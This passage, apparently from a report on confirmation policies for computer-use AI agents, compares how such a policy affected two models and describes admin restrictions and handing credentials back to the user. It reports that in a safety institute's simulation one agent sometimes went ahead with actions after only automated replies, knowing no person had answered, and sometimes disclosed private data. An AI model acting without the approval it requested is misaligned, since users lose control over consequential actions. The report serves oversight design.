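The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, which has fewer unintended outcomes for confirmation to prevent. If the policy adds one $1 question per task, preventing one unintended outcome costs about $9 with Sol (1 / 0.108) and $250 with Astra (1 / 0.004). Preventing one unauthorised transaction costs about $3 with Sol and $40 with Astra. These figures are rough because the number of questions is assumed and the tests were harder than ordinary work. They still support confirming payments with either model, but a general habit of asking is harder to justify with Astra.

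The policy had no clear effect on Astra's data disclosures. An agent can follow a rule about purchases because it can identify a purchase before making it. But it may not recognise that a document contains private notes, and then it has no reason to ask before sharing it.

An agent that asks may also fail to wait for the answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). In some cases, its reasoning showed that it knew no person had answered. The software around the model should therefore hold consequential actions until the user approves them.

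Organisations can enforce other limits in the same way. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, administrators can restrict which websites and desktop programs the agent may use, whether it may upload or download files, and when a person must confirm an action. OpenAI also left company access off by default at launch. These limits still apply when the agent misreads a dialog or is misled by a false one. Auto-review instead has a model review some risky commands, so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

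The user has to enter passwords and solve CAPTCHAs personally, not just approve the agent doing so. The agent should explain what it needs and leave the keyboard and mouse alone until the user has finished. It should take a new screenshot before continuing, since the user may have closed a window or changed something else.

If the user isn't available, the agent can do the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. It might enter the supplier's payment as a draft, finish filing the other invoices and then stop. It should report that the payment hasn't been sent and explain why.
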